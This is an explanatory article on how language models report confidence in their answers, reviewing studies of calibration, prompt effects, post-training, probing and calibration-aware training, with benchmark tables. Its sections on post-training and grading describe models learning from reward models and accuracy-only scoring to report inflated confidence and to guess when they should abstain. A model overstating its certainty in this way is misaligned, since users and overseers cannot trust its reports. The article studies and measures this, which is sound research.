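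On average, the models reported at least 95% confidence for 91.7% of their answers. The figure was 72.4% for the least extreme model and above 87% for the other six. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave more than 500 answers and never reported confidence below 50%. Five of the seven models got between 59% and 76% of the questions right, so their confidence was far too high on this test. AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, only a little better than chance.

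These AUROC values depend on a small number of answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and reports 95% confidence in 90 of its answers and less in the other ten. Even if those ten are all wrong, its AUROC is only 0.67, because the 70 right answers are tied with the other 20 wrong ones. A user who checked every answer below 95% would find only ten of the 30 errors.

The models may have more information about their answers than they report. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), a follow-up on Gemma 3 4B, found that the model reported near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions, with 57.2% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.55. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations had an AUROC of about 0.8 on the same questions. This shows that a model can report nearly constant confidence even when its internal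 state differs between right and wrong answers. But the classifier learned from answers already marked right or wrong, so the result doesn't show that the model could have reported better confidence unaided.

Cacioli then tried to train the model to report more useful confidence. The target confidence for each training question depended on how many of ten sampled answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The planned version used only questions on which the model's most common answer was right, so nearly all the targets were high, and AUROC fell to 0.51. When Cacioli added the questions on which the most common answer was wrong, AUROC rose to 0.77 on new trivia questions.

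The retrained model almost always reported a confidence of either 95% or 5%. Its answers were right 77% of the time at 95% and 22% of the time at 5%. Its confidence was much more useful than before but still poorly calibrated, off by about 17 or 18 points at both values. Its accuracy also fell by 7.5 points. Cacioli tried this second version only after seeing the first one fail, and on a single model, so the result needs replication.

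### What counts as an invalid signal

Cacioli treats the near-constant confidence of the seven small models as a failure of validity rather than calibration. The distinction comes from personality questionnaires. If someone answers "true" to every item, psychologists don't interpret the person's scores, because the answers reflect a habit of responding rather than the content of the questions. Cacioli argues that testers should likewise check that a model's confidence varies with correctness before they calculate its calibration.

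The study of the seven models counted confidence of 50% or more as high and anything less as low. It classed a model's confidence as Invalid if the model used fewer than three distinct values, or if more than 95% of its reports fell on the same side of 50%. For the remaining models, it also looked for any of three patterns, with margins for chance:

- at least 95% of wrong answers had high confidence
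- at least half of right answers had low confidence
- wrong answers had high confidence more often than right ones.

All seven models were Invalid by these rules. But a model that reported 90% to 99% confidence in its right answers and 55% to 65% in its wrong ones would also be Invalid, because all its reports are above 50%, even though its AUROC would be 1. An Invalid result therefore shows that a model's confidence is useless to someone who accepts every answer above 50%, not that it carries no information.

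A later paper, *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026), shows the same problem in real data. It applied a revised version of the rules to 33 models that had answered up to 1,500 multiple-choice exam questions. The median model reported confidence of 90% or more on 91% of the questions. 24 of the 33 models were Invalid when the dividing line was 50%, but 28 or 29 were Valid when it was 90% or 95%. In the revised version, Valid means that confidence measurably tracked correctness. The mean AUROC was 0.70. Most of these models did distinguish between their answers, but only within the top few points of the scale.

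A few models reported nearly constant confidence. Gemma 3 1B reported exactly 100% on 96% of the questions, with an AUROC of 0.50. Cacioli also reanalysed published results for Qwen1.5 7B on ten sets of questions. That model reported at most six distinct confidence values on any set, and its AUROC never exceeded 0.51.

The study of seven models had cited a comparison in which models classed as Invalid had a much lower average AUROC than Valid ones. In the later paper, Cacioli also withdrew this comparison as validation of the original rules, because the classification and the AUROC came from the same answers and because the software had recorded some refusals as confident wrong answers. The measured concentration of confidence near 100% doesn't depend on that comparison, so it is better evidence about the small models than the label "Invalid".

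### Three checks for uninformative confidence

A tester can detect constant or nearly constant confidence with three checks, using only the model's reported confidence and a record of which answers were right.

**Spread of reported values.** The tester counts the distinct confidence values a model reports and calculates the share of its answers that have the most common value. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) reports both measures for nine models on three tasks with two possible answers. The models used between 1 and 13 distinct values, with a median of 6, and in the median case 58% of answers had the same value. GPT-5 nano used a single value on each task, although it got only 62% to 66% of the answers right.

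The number of distinct confidence levels a model reports limits how finely users can filter its answers. If 58% of answers have the same confidence, no threshold will select exactly the most confident half. Asking for more precise numbers didn't solve this problem. When Sun and colleagues requested three decimal places, the scores separated the two classes less well in all six cases they tested.

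A wide spread in reported confidence can be noise, in which case the AUROC will be close to 0.5. Measuring the AUROC requires enough wrong answers, and accurate models give few of them. Cacioli calculates that a tester needs at least 35 errors to establish that a model keeps high confidence on nearly all its wrong answers, even if every error in the sample fits the pattern. A model that is right 95% of the time would make 35 errors in about 700 questions.

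To check whether a model's confidence responds to difficulty, a tester can compare how much mean confidence and accuracy fall between easy and hard questions. If accuracy falls from 95% to 40% while mean confidence stays at 95%, confidence isn't responding to difficulty. If mean confidence falls to 90%, it is responding, but far too little. The tester can sort questions by how many other models get them right. Sorting them by the tested model's own right and wrong answers would only repeat the AUROC check.

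The last two checks can give different results. Suppose a model reports 95% for every question on the easy test and 60% for every question on the hard one, and its accuracy is 95% and 40%, as before. If both tests have the same number of questions, AUROC is 0.81 across all the answers, because most of the wrong answers are on the hard test. Within each test, it is 0.5. This model's confidence would help a user decide which kind of question to trust it on, but not which answers to check within a set of equally hard questions.

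## What determines the number a model reports?

A model's reported confidence depends on how the tester asks for it, on the answer the model is judging, and on the model's training. The request alone can make a large difference. Wu and colleagues removed most of Llama 3.3's penalty for overconfidence by asking it for three candidate answers instead of one. Testers can vary the request while keeping everything else the same, so experiments have established more about the effects of requests than about the effects of training.

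### The same answer in different contexts

Studies that compare reported confidence with token confidence disagree about which is better calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested how much the comparison depends on the measurement. The study ran five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, for 20 combinations in all. Each model answered every question and reported the probability that its answer was right.

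Kim and Kang then kept the answer, its reported confidence and its right-or-wrong label fixed. They changed only the text in front of the answer when they measured its token confidence. This text matters because a model assigns each token a probability given everything that comes before it. There were three contexts:

- In the bare context, the model received the question followed by "Answer:", and its reply began with the answer.
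- In the "Answer:" context, it received only the question, and its reply began with "Answer:".
- In the "Guess:" context, it received the original request for a best guess and a probability, and its reply began with "Guess:". The model had produced the answer in this context.

| Score for the same answers | Mean ECE | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Reported confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token confidence, bare context | 0.309 | 0.568 |
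| Token confidence, "Answer:" context | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token confidence, "Guess:" context | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The average ECE of token confidence was almost the same in all three contexts, even though mean token confidence was 15% in the bare context and 73% in the "Guess:" context. Token confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations in the bare context, and above accuracy in all 20 in the "Guess:" context. The "Guess:" context therefore usually gave better calibration when a model got more than half the questions right, but never when it got fewer than half right.

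For each combination, Kim and Kang calculated the difference between the ECE of reported confidence and the ECE of token confidence. In the bare context, the absolute value of this difference averaged 0.304. Switching to the "Guess:" context changed the difference by 0.287 on average. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the switch changed which score was better calibrated, counting only changes too large to attribute to chance.

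The context also changed which answers had the highest token confidence. AUROC rose in all 20 combinations between the bare and "Guess:" contexts, which a uniform increase in confidence could not have caused. Moving the word "Answer:" into the model's reply had little effect. Most of the change came from adding an instruction to give only a short guess, which was enough to remove the lead in AUROC that reported confidence had in the bare context. That instruction didn't mention confidence, so two testers who both avoid asking for confidence can still reach different conclusions.

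The grading rule also mattered, but only in some contexts. Requiring an exact match with the reference answer lowered measured accuracy by about 11 points. In the bare context, token confidence was too low and reported confidence was too high, so lower accuracy moved closer to the first and further from the second, changing the difference between their ECEs by 0.181. In the "Guess:" context, both were already too high and the difference changed by only 0.005. Estimating ECE another way never changed the difference by more than 0.027.

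Kim and Kang turned these results into a checklist. Anyone comparing reported and token confidence should state:

- the prompt and settings that produced the answer
- that token confidence and the right-or-wrong label both refer to the model's own answer
- the full text in front of the answer when measuring token confidence, including the chat formatting, and where the answer starts
- how they combined the probabilities of the answer's tokens
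- the grading rule and the answer format
- a measure of ranking, such as AUROC, as well as ECE
- how they estimated ECE and grouped the answers
- the margin of error for the difference between the scores
- the source and exact wording of the answer, if the model is judging one that the tester supplied.

The experiment shows directly that context changes token confidence. Four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed the same shift. Kim and Kang didn't test closed models, long answers or models that reason before they answer.

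### Whose answer the model is judging

Kim and Kang also supplied answers themselves and had the models write only the probability. On trivia questions, the models gave a correct answer 11 points more confidence when it appeared in the question set's main spelling than when it appeared in another accepted form. The main spelling was much closer to how the models wrote their own correct answers.

A correct answer got only 6 points more confidence on average than another model's wrong answer to the same question. The correct answer got less confidence in 22% of pairs and the same confidence in 46%. Reported confidence fell to 18% on average when the supplied answer belonged to a different question. The models could therefore reject an obviously unsuitable answer, but barely distinguished a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

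Presenting an answer as the model's own further raises the model's confidence in it. Chat models receive a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the assistant's. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) put the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn, then asked the model how confident it was. They tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, mainly on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.

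Mean confidence was higher for answers in the assistant's turn on all three measures: 18 points higher when the model gave a percentage, 27 points higher when it chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high", and 16 points higher when confidence was the token probability of "true" after the model was asked whether the answer was correct. The table shows the results for percentages, including a check on OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

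| Test | Extra confidence in the assistant's turn | Extra ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Six open models, MMLU with options | 18.1 points | 17.9 points |
| Six open models, MMLU without options | 16.5 points | 14.8 points |
| Six open models, maths word problems | 10.1 points | 8.0 points |
| Six open models, questions about common misconceptions | 8.0 points | 6.3 points |
| GPT-5.2, MMLU with options | 11.2 points | 8.7 points |

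On the multiple-choice questions, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put each of the four options in the assistant's turn, one at a time. Three quarters of these "own" answers were therefore wrong, and the model would often not have chosen the answer it was given. The request also referred to "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. The experiment shows that presenting an answer as the model's own raises confidence, but it doesn't separate the effect of the assistant's turn from the effect of the word "your".

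Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest, as an interpretation of the results, that a model treats having produced an answer as a reason to trust it. Kim and Kang found a smaller preference for a model's own answers that doesn't depend on labelling them. When a model had got a question wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer, although both appeared in the same place and nothing identified which model wrote them. The model may simply rate an answer as more plausible when it is the one the model would give.

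Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence. This reduced ECE and the Brier score in their tests. But the models were heavily overconfident, so lowering all their confidence would have improved both scores, and the results don't show that the method makes wrong answers easier to find. Much of the overconfidence also remained. Only one of four options could be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%, but the average total was between 135% and 243% even when the options appeared in the user's turn.

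### What changes in post-training

A base model is a model trained only to predict text, before post-training turns it into an assistant. There is reason to expect its token probabilities to be calibrated, because its training minimises log loss, which is a proper scoring rule. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that if a model gave too much total probability to the texts it considers most likely, scaling that probability down would reduce its loss, so training should remove the error. This argument applies to the probabilities a model assigns to text, not to the percentages it writes about its own answers.

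Post-training usually makes calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of their six models on MMLU, and also ran the post-trained versions without the chat format. The table gives the average ECE over all four options of each question.

| Version | ECE of token confidence | ECE of reported percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6 points | 39 points |
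| Post-trained, without chat format | 19 points | 55 points |
| Post-trained, with chat format | 22 points | 61 points |

Most of the increase appeared without the chat format, so the format can't be the main cause. Post-training also raised accuracy by about 4 points. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller increase across 30 open models on eight classification tasks. The average ECE of reported confidence was 19 points for base models and 29 for post-trained ones. The prompts for base models included two worked examples, while those for post-trained models had formatting instructions instead, which may account for some of the difference.

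These comparisons show the effect of post-training as a whole. They can't show which part of it causes that effect, because post-training combines several methods and kinds of data. There are two main proposals about the cause.

First, human preferences can influence the number a model reports. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Leng and colleagues found in 2025 that reward models often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct. Suppose two responses give the same answer, but one reports 95% confidence and the other 60%. If the reward model scores the first higher, training will make the language model more likely to report 95% confidence, for wrong answers as well as right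 ones.

The second proposal is that rewarding correct answers concentrates a model's probability on one answer. Suppose a model gives one answer a 60% chance of being right and another 40%, and writes each that often. It will be right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If it always wrote the first answer, it would be right 60% of the time and earn more reward. Training therefore pushes its token confidence and sampling agreement towards 100%, although its accuracy can't rise above 60%. Xiao and colleagues gave a similar explanation in 2025 for training on human preferences.

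A reward that checks only the answer doesn't depend on the confidence the model reports. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems and rewarded only correct answers. On maths tests, its accuracy rose from 59% to 64% and the ECE of its reported confidence fell from 34 to 32 points. On other kinds of questions, accuracy fell from 45% to 44% and ECE rose from 47 to 52 points. The model was already overconfident before this training, which left most of that overconfidence in place.

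### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers test models also encourages overconfidence. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average, while abstaining scores 0. A model that guesses on 100 questions with a 10% chance each time gains about 10 points and makes about 90 errors. An otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" to those questions makes no errors on them but gets a lower score. Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, so they can unintentionally favour models that guess.

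A follow-up article in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

The traditional remedy is to subtract points for errors, as the Behavioral Alignment Score does. With a 1-point penalty, answering is worthwhile only if the answer has more than a 50% chance of being right. This threshold rises to 75% with a 3-point penalty and 90% with a 9-point penalty. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers.

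Four models answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first without any stated penalty. They were also tested with a simple method for reducing errors, in which each model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The table shows each model's score without and with this method.

| Model | Accuracy, without → with | Score when errors lose 1 point, without → with |
|---|---|---|
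| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 |

A developer would reject the method for all four models if judging by accuracy alone, but would adopt it if subtracting a point for each error. Even without the method, stating the 1-point penalty in the question raised every model's penalised score, for example from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5. The models therefore adjusted somewhat to the penalty, but not enough. When the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than never answering.

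The experiment shows which behaviour each scoring system favours, but not that accuracy scores caused the overconfidence of current models, because Kalai and colleagues didn't train models under different scoring systems and compare the results. Guessing is also different from reporting high confidence. A model could guess and report 10% confidence, and under ordinary grading that number wouldn't affect its score. The argument therefore better explains why models answer when they should abstain than why they report 95% confidence.

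### What the model's internal state contains

Reported confidence could be poor because a model has no information about whether it is right, or because it doesn't use the information it has. Cacioli's classifier separated right from wrong answers using the activations of Gemma 3 4B, which suggests that the model has at least some information it doesn't use when reporting confidence.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) examines how this information relates to the number a model reports, using Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At each step, a model's activations form a list of thousands of numbers. A linear probe predicts something about the model from a weighted sum of these numbers, and its weights define a direction in the space of possible activations.

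Miao and Ungar trained one probe to predict how often the model would get a question right over 50 attempts, using activations from a prompt that didn't mention confidence. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, this probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. They trained another probe to predict reported confidence, using a prompt that asked for confidence but no answer. They compared the two probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity stayed below 0.04 throughout the network.

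This means the two probes use almost entirely different patterns of activation. It is weaker evidence that the model itself represents accuracy and confidence separately, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, and because the two probes used different prompts. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity, and these were about as far apart as random sets.

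When the prompt asked for both confidence and a solution, the activation directions for high confidence and high accuracy became opposed, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar attribute this to interference from reasoning. But they report using activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the opposition seems to come from the request itself.

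Steering gives stronger evidence, because it changes the activations and measures the effect on the reported number. Miao and Ungar used 11 instructions to make a model report confidence from very low to very high on the same questions. They calculated the average difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence replies, then added or subtracted multiples of it while the model wrote its confidence. On competition maths problems, this moved Llama 3.1 8B's mean confidence from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. The difference in activations therefore affects the reported number and doesn't just correlate with it.

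They then used the accuracy probe to choose a target confidence for each question and steered the model towards it. On the maths problems, ECE fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. These figures compare the average of 50 confidence reports with the share of 50 attempts that were right, so they measure how well the model judges its chances on a question, not whether it can tell a right attempt from a wrong one. The method also needs access to the model's activations and marked answers to train the probe, and anyone with both could show users the probe's estimate directly.

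Miao and Ungar conclude that models know how likely they are to be right but fail to report it. They show that a probe can extract useful information and that steering can put it into the reported number, but whether the model could use the information without this help is a matter of interpretation. In the 30 models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the correlation between reported confidence and token confidence across questions averaged only 0.135. Adding praise or criticism to the prompt raised reported confidence without bringing it closer to token confidence.

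### Training that rewards calibration

If a reward ignores reported confidence, training has no direct reason to make it accurate. Users can correct the numbers afterwards by recalibration, but developers can also include confidence in the reward. One method, known as RLCR, combines correctness with the Brier score:

reward = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and c is the reported confidence. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

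p² − (c − p)²

As with the Brier score alone, a model earns the most reward on average by reporting its actual chance of being right. The first term also rewards it for choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without that term, a model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence.

In practice, a model can only learn from the confidence values it tries during training. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three models and found that fewer than 5% of responses reported confidence below 50%, so training had few low values to reward. In a simplified model of the training process, they show that the push towards each value is

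πᵢ × (uᵢ − J)

where πᵢ is the probability that the model reports value i, uᵢ is the expected reward for that value, and J is the average reward over all the values the model reports. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model reports 95% confidence 99% of the time and 40% the other 1%. The push towards 40% is then about 25 times weaker than if the model reported each value half the time.

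Their solution, CalibSFT, is an extra stage of training that widens the range of reported confidence before reinforcement learning, the stage that uses the reward. It works as follows:

1. The model answers each training question 50 times.
2. Each response gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 responses are right, the success rate is 60%, so the target is 80% for right responses and 30% for wrong ones.
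3. The training set includes equal numbers of responses for each target value. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0% or 100%.
4. The model learns to report the target confidence for every response, but learns the reasoning and answer only from correct responses.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, which Wang and colleagues trained on maths and tested on eight sets of maths problems and eight sets of other questions.

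| Training | Maths: accuracy | Maths: ECE | Maths: AUROC | Other: accuracy | Other: ECE | Other: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 59% | 34 points | 0.72 | 45% | 47 points | 0.66 |
| Reward for correctness only | 64% | 32 points | 0.73 | 44% | 52 points | 0.64 |
| CalibSFT only | 59% | 14 points | 0.80 | 46% | 25 points | 0.61 |
| RLCR only | 65% | 14 points | 0.82 | 44% | 31 points | 0.69 |
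| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67% | 9 points | 0.86 | 46% | 18 points | 0.71 |

The clearest evidence that the reward affects reported confidence comes from comparing RLCR with rewarding correctness only. Accuracy was nearly the same, but RLCR more than halved ECE on maths. Adding CalibSFT further improved calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods Wang and colleagues tried. Adding it to RLCR also improved their results for a small Gemma model.

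Wang and colleagues attribute the benefit to the wider range of confidence values available during reinforcement learning. The mathematics supports this explanation, but CalibSFT also trains the model on well-calibrated targets, and CalibSFT alone lowered ECE on maths from 34 to 14 points. The comparison in the table can't separate the effect of the wider range from the effect of the targets.

Calibration learned from maths carried over only partly to other questions. Even after both stages, ECE on those questions was 18 points, twice as high as on maths. CalibSFT alone nearly halved ECE on them but made AUROC slightly worse. The model had learned to report lower confidence on unfamiliar kinds of questions, but its confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

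## What have tests of many models found?

Tests of many models usually find that reported confidence is higher than accuracy, especially on hard questions. On easy questions, the same models are often underconfident. The gap varies widely between models. In two of five recent tests, part of the gap probably comes from how the testers recorded or scored the answers.

### Expert-level exam questions

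Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions on dozens of academic subjects, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in January 2025. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) say in *Humanity's Last Exam* that the questions have clear, checkable answers that a quick internet search won't find. The organisers kept only questions that leading models had failed, so low scores at launch were partly by design. Each model gives an answer and a confidence, and OpenAI's o3-mini checks the answer against the reference answer.

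When *Humanity's Last Exam* launched, models got less than 10% of its questions right and had RMS calibration errors above 80 points, according to Scale Labs' public leaderboard. By 24 November 2026, the top model got 54.8% right and had a calibration error of 39 points. Higher accuracy alone could explain most of this improvement. A model that always reported 95% confidence would have an error of 90 points if it got 5% of the questions right, and 40 points if it got 55% right.

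The models in second and third place are easier to compare because both got about 46.5% of the questions right. The second-place model has a calibration error of 20 points, while the third-place model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, has an error of 51 points. Since their accuracy is about the same, the difference must come from the confidence they reported. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* gives the same scores for Gemini in a table of Scale's results from May 2026.

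A model's RMS calibration error is at least as large as the gap between its mean confidence and its accuracy, so the second-placed model's mean confidence was at most about 67%. A model with Gemini's accuracy would have the same error as Gemini if it reported 97% confidence for every answer. The second-placed model's smaller error doesn't show that its confidence helps users find its mistakes, because a model with the same accuracy that reported 60% for every answer would have an error of only about 14 points.

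The table combines figures from that entry, an earlier version of *Humanity's Last Exam*, and Scale's February 2026 results. The last column shows the error each model would have if it reported 100% for every answer.

| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 points | 54 points |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 points | 56 points |
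| Muse Spark (Meta) | 40.6% | 50 points | 59 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 points | 64 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 points | 66 points |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 points | 68 points |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 24.4% | 67 points | 76 points |
| GLM 4.5 (Z.ai) | 8.3% | 79 points | 92 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 5.7% | 83 points | 94 points |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5% | 77 points | 95 points |
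| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 4.4% | 80 points | 96 points |

Gemini's calibration error is the closest to that of a model that is always certain. GPT-5.4 Pro, with nearly the same accuracy, is 18 points below it. The differences are just as large among less accurate models. On the November leaderboard, seven models have accuracies between 18% and 22%, but their calibration errors range from 34 to 72 points.

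Mistakes in the exam also affect these scores. *HLE-Verified* (2026) warns that ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers can distort comparisons between models. If a reference answer is wrong, a model that gives the right answer with high confidence looks overconfident. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the reference answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

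Calibration results for the newest models are scarce. Scale Labs reports an accuracy of 46.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 but doesn't give its calibration error, and the other four tests don't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

### Hard and easy questions

All the questions in Humanity's Last Exam are hard, so it can't show whether the same models are also overconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues, at Berkeley and the University of Southern California, tested 11 models released up to mid-2025 on six sets of questions of varying difficulty. They preregistered the study, committing to their main analyses in advance. On average, the models reported 88% confidence and answered 79% of the questions correctly.

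That 9-point gap depends on the mix of questions. The table gives the average across all 11 models for each question set.

| Question set | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school logic puzzles | 59% | 84% | 25 points |
| Judging supplied answers, about half of them false | 52% | 69% | 17 points |
| True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | 10 points |
| Life expectancy | 53% | 61% | 7 points |
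| Science trivia | 96% | 91% | −5 points |
| SAT reading questions | 94% | 82% | −12 points |

If every question counts equally, these figures give an overall confidence of 81% and an accuracy of 72%. Both are lower than the published averages, but the gap is still 9 points. The gap would have been larger if the test had included more law school puzzles, and might have disappeared with more reading questions.

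The averages also hide large differences between models. On the law school puzzles, four models got at least 95% right, while the other seven got between 29% and 45%. Those seven had average confidence between 64% and 90%, and each was overconfident by at least 26 points. Among the four accurate models, OpenAI's o3 was underconfident by 15 points. Michael and colleagues removed every puzzle that any model had failed to answer in a usable form, which left only 86 of the original 230, so a difference of a few points between models could be chance.

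No model was the best calibrated on every set. On true-or-false trivia, o3 had the lowest ECE (0.04) and Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest (0.15). On science trivia, their positions reversed, with 0.15 for o3 and 0.03 for Gemini. o3 reported about 83% confidence on both sets, while Gemini reported 99% on the first and 95% on the second. The models' accuracy was about 85% on the first set and 98% on the second, so it was closer to o3's confidence on the first and to Gemini's on the second.

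### Questions with a known chance of success

The six sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. To vary only the difficulty, Michael and colleagues created LifeEval, the set of life-expectancy questions. In a typical question, the model guesses a person's age at death from their sex and an age they have already reached. It also reports how likely its guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the true age, and a wider margin makes the question easier.

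No real person's death decides whether the guess is right. Michael and colleagues calculated the chance of success from US Social Security life tables, which give the probability that someone who reaches a certain age will die before the next birthday. For example, suppose that this probability is 30% at age 100, 35% at 101 and 40% at 102. If a model guesses that a 100-year-old will die at 101, with a margin of one year, the guess covers all three ages. The chance that it is right is

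0.30 + (0.70 × 0.35) + (0.70 × 0.65 × 0.40) = 0.727

A well-calibrated model would report about 73%. Testers know the chance for every question, so they can compare it directly with the reported confidence instead of averaging over many right and wrong answers.

The models' confidence didn't change enough with difficulty. With a margin of one year, they reported 34.2% confidence on average, but their actual chance of being right was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they reported 80.5%, but the actual chance was 92.0%.

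Michael and colleagues measured this effect with a slope, which shows how much overconfidence rises as questions get harder. They defined a question's difficulty as the chance that even the best possible guess would be wrong. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, while a slope of 1 means confidence stays the same however hard the question is. The table also shows how often a model's written reasoning contained strong signs that it knew specific figures from the life tables.

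| Model | Type | Mean confidence | ECE | Slope | Strong signs of life-table knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53% | 0.025 | 0.09 | 71% |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54% | 0.029 | 0.19 | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 57% | 0.031 | 0.05 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 53% | 0.040 | 0.18 | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 50% | 0.063 | 0.33 | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 60% | 0.085 | 0.60 | 0% |
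| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 64% | 0.098 | 0.19 | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 64% | 0.124 | 0.78 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 60% | 0.142 | 0.94 | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 72% | 0.185 | 0.87 | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 80% | 0.267 | 1.00 | 0% |

Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of almost exactly 1, so its confidence hardly depended on difficulty, even though every question included the width of the margin. Its guesses about age were nearly as good as the other models'. All the models except Llama 3.1 8B had an average chance of success between 53% and 55%, compared with 57% for the best possible guesses. The differences in ECE therefore come almost entirely from the confidence the models reported.

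The average ECE was 0.037 for the models sold as reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and 0.150 for the chat models. Memorization of the life tables could explain part of this advantage, because a model can use the figures to work out the right confidence. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no sign of memorization and still had an ECE of 0.040. When Michael and colleagues kept only responses with no sign of memorization, the averages were 0.044 for the reasoning models and 0.133 for the chat models, though this left fewer than 50 responses for each of three reasoning models.

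### Fifteen models on private questions

ConfidenceBench, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues released in July 2026, keeps its 200 questions private so that they can't end up in training data. There are 50 questions of each of four types:

- spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it
- calculations in which one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option
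- exact words from well-known books
- "unknowable" questions, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

The table gives the average over three runs for each model. GPT-5 appears three times because the test used three settings for how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Respondent | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0% |
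| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0% |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0% |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 | 4% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.121 | 75.8% | 0.076 | 2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.131 | 72.1% | 0.091 | 12% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.133 | 70.5% | 0.083 | 19% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 | 74.9% | 0.078 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0% |
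| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 60.6% | 0.188 | 6% |
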